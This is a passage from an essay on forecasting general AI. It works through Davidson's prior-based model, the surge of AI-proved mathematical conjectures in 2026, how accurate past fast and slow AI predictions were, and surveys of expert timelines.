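This falls to one-half when *k* = *a* + *n* − 1, so that is the median wait. With *a* = 300 and *n* = 70, the chance of no success in ten years is 369/379, or 97.4%, which leaves a 2.6% chance of general AI by the end of 2036. The median wait is 369 years, which gives a median date of 2395. AI Impacts calculated a similar date, 2392, from Hanson's experts, but the match is a coincidence.

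| First-year chance | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance after 70 failures | Median wait from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

The table weakens the argument that general AI must be far off because people have failed to build it for so long. Seventy years of failure lower the ten-year chance only from 3.2% to 2.6% for a forecaster who started at 1/300. A forecaster who now gives a 1% chance must have given one nearly that low before anyone had tried. These failures are good evidence against someone who was confident of quick success in 1956, but they should hardly change the estimate of someone who always expected a hard problem.

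The forecaster also has to choose how much failures should lower the chance of success. Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial, and setting *a* = 300 is like having seen one success and 299 failures. Davidson also allowed the number of imaginary successes, *v*, to be more or less than one. The chance of success on the next trial is then 1 / (*a* + *n*/*v*), so the same number of failures lowers the chance more when *v* is smaller.

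He thought values from 0.5 to 1 were reasonable. With *v* = 0.1, a forecaster who started at 1/100 would drop to 1/1,100 after a century of failure, which is an overreaction because the failure was never very surprising. With *v* = 10, she would drop only to 1/110, which seems too stubborn. The choice of *v* matters far less than the choice of *a*. For *a* = 300, halving *v* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ten-year chance from 2.6% to about 2.2%.

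### Setting the starting chance from past cases

Davidson took *a* from the histories of other hard problems. Suppose past cases suggest a chance *q* of success within the first *m* years. Rearranging the formula gives

*a* = 1 + *m* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

His favourite reference class was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a 50% chance of success within 75 years, which gives *a* = 76. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he also made a more cautious estimate of 25% in the first 100 years, which gives *a* = 301. An optimistic estimate of 50% in 50 years gives *a* = 51.

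Another class was technology that transformed work and society. Such changes are rare, and many people doubt general AI because its effects would be so large. To quantify that doubt, Davidson assumed that two developments on this scale had occurred, and that the chance of another in any year depends on how much technology progresses that year. General AI is only one possible development of this kind, so its chance must be lower than the total. He concluded that *a* should be above 130. Two cases are a very small sample, and he allowed that the true number of comparable developments might be zero.

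The third class was notable mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year, which suggests *a* = 170. Davidson thought this class had the best data but was the least relevant, because settling one precise question is not much like building general AI.

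| Past cases | Value of *a* | Chance of general AI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious projects, optimistic | 50 | 7.8% |
| Ambitious projects, cautious | 300 | 2.6% |
| Transformative technologies | above 130 | below 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 170 | 4.0% |

The estimate in the conjecture row is arguably too low. It takes AI Impacts' figure of 1/170 a year and reduces it for AI's seventy years without success. The conjectures behind that figure had already gone unproved for years, so the reduction may count the same difficulty twice. Without the reduction, a constant chance of 1/170 a year gives 5.7% over ten years.

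Davidson also considered applying the same method to other inventions. He supposed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success, we would expect a revolution every few years, which doesn't happen. This was one reason he preferred *a* to be at least 100. He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000, with a central value of 300, but considered all of these arguments fairly weak.

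### When to start counting, and what to count

Counting from 1956 is natural, but other starting years are possible. Davidson considered starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computers about as powerful as a human brain. On that view, earlier failures are weak evidence because nobody had powerful enough hardware. Starting in 2000 leaves 26 failures and raises the ten-year chance from 2.6% to 3.0% if *a* = 300, or from 7.8% to 12% if *a* = 50.

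A sceptic could instead argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. Counting each of those seven thousand years as a failure would cut the ten-year chance to 0.14%, but an early year should count as much less than a full attempt at general AI. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern ones. Adding those failures to the seventy since 1956 gives a ten-year chance of 1.7–1.9%.

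A larger change comes from counting effort instead of years. Only a handful of people worked on AI in 1960, so it is odd to treat 1960 and 2026 as equal attempts. Davidson therefore defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He used a percentage because he did not know even roughly how much work general AI would take. If each researcher's year counted as a trial, a field that kept growing exponentially could fail for a thousand years without becoming any less likely to succeed in the next year.

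He assumed that research in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for the United States from 1930 to 2014. AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% steps as a year of 4.3% growth, so each year of AI research counts as 2.5 typical years. The 70 years without success become about 174, and the next ten become about 25. With *a* = 300, the chance of no success is 473/498. The chance of general AI by the end of 2036 is therefore 5.0%, almost twice the figure from counting calendar years.

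The estimated chance can rise further if a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run to date. Davidson's main estimate was that five doublings of compute should count as much as one doubling of all past research. He based this on image recognition, where efficiency rose 44-fold, or about 5.5 doublings, while total AI research roughly doubled. At 4.3% growth a year, research doubles in about 16.5 years, so each doubling of compute counts as about 3.3 typical years.

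Davidson started from the compute that one dollar bought in 1956. If the largest runs have grown fourfold a year since GPT-3 in 2020, AI research had used up about 230 typical years by the end of 2026. Another decade of fourfold growth would add 66 more, and with *a* = 300 the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 would be 11%. If growth immediately fell to 1.3-fold a year, the decade would add only about 12, and the chance would be 2.3%, slightly below the result from counting calendar years. The sceptic's case therefore depends on slower growth in compute when years are counted this way.

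### The 2021 forecast for 2036

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial. In his central case he gave each a weight of 30%, and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that general AI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failures up to 2020, so that versions in which success by then was more likely counted for less. In 2021 this gave an 8% chance of general AI by the end of 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The figure for 2036 ranged from 1% with less favourable assumptions to 18% with more favourable ones. He chose the weights by intuition and said that other people using the method would get different answers.

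Davidson's target was also harder to reach than minimal competence. It required programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. An easier target should have a higher chance of being reached, but he admitted that his judgments might be too rough to reflect a small change in the definition.

General AI, by Davidson's demanding definition, had not arrived by 2025, which by his calculation lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. But spending since 2021 has probably run well ahead of his assumption. His central case had the largest training run costing $1 billion in 2036, and Anthropic paid almost ten times that for compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, although much of this went on serving customers. A simple average of the 2.6%, 5.0% and 11% from the three ways of counting is about 6%, and it would be lower if growth in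 compute slowed.

### How the conjecture rate broke

The class with the best data lasted five years. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and in December 2026 counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any single year of that earlier period was four.

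At 1 in 170 a year, a hundred problems should produce about 0.3 solutions in six months, so the actual number was about a hundred times higher than expected. The two lists of problems differ, but that can't explain the gap. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year from a hundred problems, which is close to the rate AI Impacts had found.

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, illustrates the same point. At the start of 2026, after 166 years without a proof, Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 168 chance that somebody would prove it that year. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with the help of the company's Claude models. One surprise of that size would mean little, since somebody will occasionally prove one of the many famous conjectures, but thirty-two in six months mean much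 more.

In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from a second set of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the full solutions at 63% of the 372, or about 234, with special cases solved in another 27%. At the old rate, about 24 of 4,000 problems would be solved each year, so the release contained about ten years' worth of solutions. This comparison is rough because many of the problems were less famous than the conjectures used to estimate the old rate. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, but roughly 94% of the 4,000 problems still had no full solution.

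The old rate described human mathematicians working at human speed, and it no longer applied once machines began solving problems too. A forecaster who kept averaging over the whole record would have been slow to notice the change. If mathematicians had resolved 30 of the top hundred problems in the 34 years before that change, the average rate would have been about 0.9% of problems a year. Adding 32 solutions from the next half-year would raise the long-run average only to 1.8%, although the recent rate is more than 50% a year. The forecaster could fix this by starting the count again in mid-2026, but nobody could have known to do so until the solutions began to appear.

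The sceptic can no longer treat a long, steady record in a technical field as a guarantee that the rate will stay the same. The yearly chance of general AI has not necessarily also risen a hundredfold, because proving theorems is only one ability, and a proof is much easier to check than most office work.

### Partial success

The main objection to counting failures is that it treats a near miss the same as a hopeless attempt. Davidson described his method as suitable for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received a yearly report on the number of AI researchers, the compute they used and whether general AI existed yet. In 2026, that person would not know that AI can write programs or prove theorems. They would read that general AI still did not exist, as they had in 1957, and would lower their estimate again.

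Under the simple count of years, each year without success adds a year to the median wait. Since a year has also passed, the median date moves two years later. But Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved to earlier dates over the previous five years. Forecasters who move their dates earlier despite these failures must be relying on evidence that the count leaves out.

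Leaving evidence out can make the method too optimistic as well. Davidson thought his near-term figures were too high, because the systems of 2021 were clearly not about to become general AI. The method also assumes the same chance of success every year, as Epoch AI's summary of the model explains, although nobody could have built general AI in 1957. Davidson tested a version in which general AI needs several separate achievements. This version gave very low chances in the early years, but after a few decades its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because by then only one achievement might be missing.

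A sceptic can make a stronger case by naming the abilities that are missing. Suppose general AI still needs three abilities, and researchers have worked on each since 1956 without success. Under Laplace's rule, each has a 12% chance of being achieved by the end of 2036. If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.2%. This is probably the strongest argument for a late date that the method allows, and it holds even with Laplace's optimistic starting chance.

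The argument's weakness is its assumption that the three missing abilities are independent, since language models have already improved at many once-separate skills together. If one advance could supply all three, the chance of getting them all would be much closer to 12% than to 0.2%. Someone making the argument in 2026 would also have to show that three abilities are still missing. Learning on the job is a good candidate for one, but the others are harder to name.

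Davidson defends the method by saying that it provides only a starting point, which the forecaster should then update with the evidence the method leaves out. He did not want the method to depend on guesses about how far AI had come, which was reasonable given how unreliable those guesses are.

Bayes' rule shows how to update. Start with the 5% chance of general AI by the end of 2036 that came from counting research effort. The new evidence is that AI can already do many self-contained computer tasks about as well as skilled adults, and can prove famous conjectures. Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing systems this capable by now if general AI is less than ten years away, and a 10% chance if it is further off. These two numbers are only illustrations. The updated chance is

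(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.030 / 0.125 = 24%

The evidence is six times as likely in the first case as in the second. This ratio raises a starting chance of 2.6% to 14%, and Laplace's 12% to 46%. Evidence against an early date lowers the ratio. If AI's inability to keep learning on the job is twice as likely when general AI is more than ten years away, the ratio falls from six to three, and the 24% estimate falls to 14%.

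A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Growth in compute is one reason AI became so capable, so someone who has already raised the starting probability because of that growth should find AI's new abilities somewhat less surprising.

The most contentious number is the 10% chance that AI would be this capable even if general AI were more than a decade away. Raising it to 30% gives a 10% chance of general AI within a decade, while lowering it to 3% gives a 51% chance. The history of AI bears on this number, because researchers have been impressed by new systems before and wrongly concluded that general AI would soon follow.

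## What the record of past AI predictions shows

Past predictions only partly fit the saying that general AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. People who distrust AI forecasts often repeat it, and if they are right, anyone who now expects general AI within twenty years is probably repeating an old mistake, and that forecast should be heavily discounted. But many forecasters since 2022 have erred in the other direction, by underestimating how fast AI would progress.

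### The early optimists

In a 1957 talk, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original wording of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960. He thinks people exaggerate it, since Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving people face to face. This is a weak defence, because people can keep a comparative advantage even over machines that do everything better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs.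 Simon's technical claim was about as strong as it sounds, and it had failed by 1980.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Critics more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which has him expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is plausible, because the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", but the forecast Minsky wrote in 1967 was wrong too.

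The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts fit the saying best. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted a machine that could design better machines by 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he moved a similar forecast to about 1994, 24 years away.

In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text was in prospect, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and much of it disappeared by the early 1990s. But Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful commercial products, so although AI disappointed investors,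 the period is a poor example of experts wrongly predicting general AI.

Simon and Minsky were unusually optimistic even in the 1960s. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". When Minsky offered bets about what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed attack on AI researchers' methods, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

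The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Roughly three-quarters thought it was at least 20 years away. A majority expected it by 2022, which was too early, but they were much less wrong than Simon.

### Testing the saying

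*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to check the saying against data. It draws on 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance or the middle of a range. He and Sotala then counted the years between each prediction and its forecast date.

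Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the 95 predictions as expert. Of those, 21 (34%) predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that the forecasts looked much like those that had already failed. They also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

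The comparison of experts with laypeople turned out to be a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained. The column they had read as "expert" recorded how a prediction was made, for instance by appeal to expert intuition, and not who had made it. Kurzweil and Good were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by profession:

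| Forecasters | Predicted 10–25 years | Predicted over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who worked on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Some of them presumably chose the work because they already thought it could succeed soon.

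A cluster of forecasts around twenty years remains, but it is weaker evidence of repeated failure than it appears. Only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and most of those 15 were decades old. A forecast from 2010 that general AI would take 20 years is still open. An edited version of the collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by the same person, so hardly anyone was publicly promising general AI in twenty years then. About 70% of the forecasts in that version come from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or one set of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

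In a companion review, Muehlhauser (2016) proposed a more careful version of the complaint. People who have no idea how long a technology will take may say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems rash and a longer one seems overconfident. He noticed that the median forecast had moved back by about one year per year, so the predicted wait never got shorter. Such forecasts contain very little information, and it was reasonable to discount them heavily before about 2016.

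Since then the pattern has broken. The forecasts that Sarma and colleagues reviewed moved to earlier dates over five years, so the expected wait shrank by more than a year each year. Forecasters could have been responding to real progress, but a wave of hype could have had the same effect. Good's expected wait also shrank between 1959 and 1962. Forecasts whose dates have already passed can help distinguish the two explanations.

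### Forecasts that were too slow

According to Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. The clearest written record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate.

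In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On three other AI tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

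The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not expect every technology to progress slowly. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

The institute began a monthly panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy groups. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Members of the public expected 50%. Todd, who joined the panel, forecast 97% for 2030 but only 32% for the end of 2026. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

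Forecasts about programming did no better. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems and that other models had already solved 3 between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks.

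The panel also forecast AI's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the time, the horizon for software tasks at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Todd says AI had already passed three hours in April.

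The largest misses were in pure mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, some thirty years later. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of them, about the equations that describe flowing fluids, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

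The institute's panel, LEAP, did somewhat better. Its *Wave 2* (2025) puts the experts' median chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those who gave low numbers pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution after the survey closed in September 2025 is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' medians for those dates are almost the same. This may be a coincidence, but the typical expert seems to have expected AI to add very little to the human rate for the next five years. Only their median for 2040, 60%, is well above the 46% that the human rate gives.

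Several forecasters gave low answers because the rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and winning the prize, which they thought made 2027 almost impossible. Others relied on the Clay Institute's president, who had said of the problems in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious." Optimists relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was within a year and a half of solving one. Pessimists tended to ignore this statement or dismiss it as corporate talk. OpenAI announced the solution about two months after that year and a half had passed.

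### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. AI did learn to analyze images, but his advice would still have misled students choosing a career in 2016.

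Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. A few weeks after that deadline, Cotra complained that one of the best models couldn't run a vending machine at a profit.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Anthropic, one of the heaviest users of AI, reported a figure of more than 80% for its own code in May 2026, eight months after the first deadline. He was right that the change was close, but his dates were too early. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period isn't over, but nothing like it has happened yet.

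The most detailed forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numerical predictions with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

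The average covers some very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of a set of real software bugs by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether it is compared with the authors' model or with the graph they published, which contained an error. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but the authors think that is a worse measure.

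A pace of 65% would delay the scenario's dates modestly. Its leap from automated programming to superintelligence takes all of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, the leap would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expect it to happen later than this division suggests, because they think growth in compute and research staff will slow. These calculations assume that the leap happens at all, and the scenario's success in 2025 is little evidence that it will.

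Dividing the actual wait by the expected wait puts short-term and long-term forecasts on the same scale. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that came true in half the expected time scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Musk, 2024: AI surpasses any single human | 1 year | 2 years so far | at least 2 |
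| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | up to 6 months | probably over 14 months | over 2 |
| *AI 2027*: one year of the scenario's progress | 1 year | 1.3–1.5 years | 1.3–1.5 |
| Expert panel, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath | over 5 years | about a year or less | about 0.2 |
| AI researchers, 2024: a famous open problem | about 30 years | under 2 years | about 0.06 |

By this measure, the recent slow forecasts missed by more than the recent fast ones. Todd similarly thinks that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. He also criticizes his own forecast, which gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

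The table is not a fair sample, however, because both of the slow forecasts are about mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and AI has improved fastest. A list of forecasts about robots and driverless cars would support the sceptics much more.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (no relation to Fred Brooks) has kept something close to such a list. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI, robots and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050, which makes his predictions easier to check than those of most sceptics.

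Many of his predictions give a date before which something will not happen. For example, he said that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. The prediction about hands still looks good, because the best systems of late 2026 often failed with real objects.

His prediction about taxis was less accurate. He did not expect that, before 2032, a driverless service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even in a limited part of one American city. Waymo opened roughly that service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, although its staff still help the cars remotely when they get stuck.

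He also predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would appear between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he counted this as correct because of ChatGPT and similar systems. That was generous, since those systems are a product of deep learning and he had been expecting something else.

A prediction that something won't happen before a certain date is wrong only if it happens sooner. Somebody who chose very late dates for everything would have an excellent record for decades, so the number of correct predictions on a list like this means little. A better measure is how many of the events that did happen came before Brooks's dates. Still, he predicted well about machines that have to work in the physical world, at a time when many companies were promising driverless cars within two or three years.

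### Test scores, sales and jobs

Forecasters have not been equally wrong about everything. At the start of 2025, 421 people filled in a survey about the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

| Question | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2% (24% soon after) | 40% | 40.7% |
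| Fixing real software bugs | 55% (72% soon after) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters, who were mostly junior AI professionals, expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Their forecast for FrontierMath was nearly right, while the panel of senior experts, forecasting a few months later, was badly wrong. The junior group probably did well because test scores are easy to extrapolate. Every new model adds a data point, and companies work hard to raise the scores.

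Even so, a forecaster can misread the graph. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the same two-point gain from a score of 10% will predict 12%, when steady progress would lead to 20%. Todd had also assumed that the faster progress that began in 2024 might fade, so he aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

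Revenue was harder to predict because forecasters had less information. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many people assumed that revenue would double or triple, but tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error. Most of the error arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in one year, which hardly anybody expected.

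Forecasts of AI revenue were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by December, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

A sceptic could reply that forecasters who expected little change in employment and economic growth have been right so far, and Todd agrees. But AI revenue can grow far faster than anyone predicted and still be hard to see in national statistics, because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the American economy. Companies can also buy an AI subscription in minutes but take years to reorganise their work around AI. Forecasts of economic effects were wrong in both directions because they covered different things. People underestimated how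 much customers would pay for AI, and some company leaders overestimated how soon whole occupations would change.

### From a few surprises to a date

The tournament results look devastating for the superforecasters if each AI question counts as a separate test. Multiplying their probabilities for the four results gives

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003

or about one chance in 32,000. The experts' probabilities multiply to about one in 500. But the four results were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all of them. If a superforecaster thought the results would stand or fall together, the chance of getting all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or one in 43. For the experts it would be 8.6%, or one in 12. That is closer to one unpleasant surprise than to four.

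The later misses are not fully independent of these either. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the famous conjectures all test mathematical reasoning, and AI improved at it mainly because developers began training models to reason at length. A forecaster who didn't foresee this would get all of these questions wrong, but progress over the next few years may depend on something else.

The direction of the errors can also change. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Progress after that was faster than forecasters expected, so anyone who had corrected for the earlier error by moving their forecasts later would have been even further off.

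Accurate short-term forecasters don't agree about the long term either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found a correlation close to zero between people's accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled, so a relationship may still emerge. There is little older evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found that they were often too vague to score.

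Someone could predict AI test scores perfectly and still be wrong about when general AI will arrive. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted test scores no better than those who expected a longer wait. Some people may expect a late date because they think scores will rise slowly, and the results since 2022 are strong evidence against that reasoning. The results hardly affect the reasoning of people who expect a late date because they think high scores are a poor guide to performance in real jobs.

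Suppose an expert in 2026 expects general AI in 2050, 24 years away, and then learns that AI's test scores are rising four times as fast as she had assumed. If she thought AI lacked only abilities like those the tests measure, the wait shrinks to six years and her date moves to 2032. If she expected half of the wait to be for something the tests don't measure, such as learning on the job, only the other half shrinks, from 12 years to three. The wait is then 15 years, and her date moves to 2041. The record gives her reason to move her date earlier, but how far depends on what she thought AI still lacked.

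## What surveyed experts and forecasters have predicted

The claim that experts expect general AI to take decades usually comes from a survey. Surveys include researchers who would never publish a forecast, so they represent a field better than famous quotations do. But researchers give very different dates depending on the wording of the question, and the most quoted answers are now several years old.

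### Surveys up to 2024

In 2006, AI researchers held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published those answers alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and defined it as a machine that can do most people's jobs at least as well as a typical person. This definition is close to minimal competence, except that it includes physical jobs. They invited 549 people and 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040.

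The 170 respondents came from four groups. Attendees of two conferences on general AI gave a median date of 2040, and attendees of a more sceptical conference on the philosophy of AI gave 2048. Members of the Greek AI association and a group of the most-cited AI authors both gave 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts and that researchers working on general AI might be predisposed to expect it early. Both points are fair, but they make little difference to the forecast, since the leading experts' median was only ten years later than that of the whole group.

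AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It kept the term HLMI but used it for a much harder target, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked other respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both targets, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

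| Survey | People who answered | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those invited) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15% of those invited) | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives them as waits of 45 and 122 years. The later figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). When AI Impacts first announced the 2022 results, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), it gave 2059 as the date for HLMI and acknowledged that omitting the FAOL answers biased the figure.

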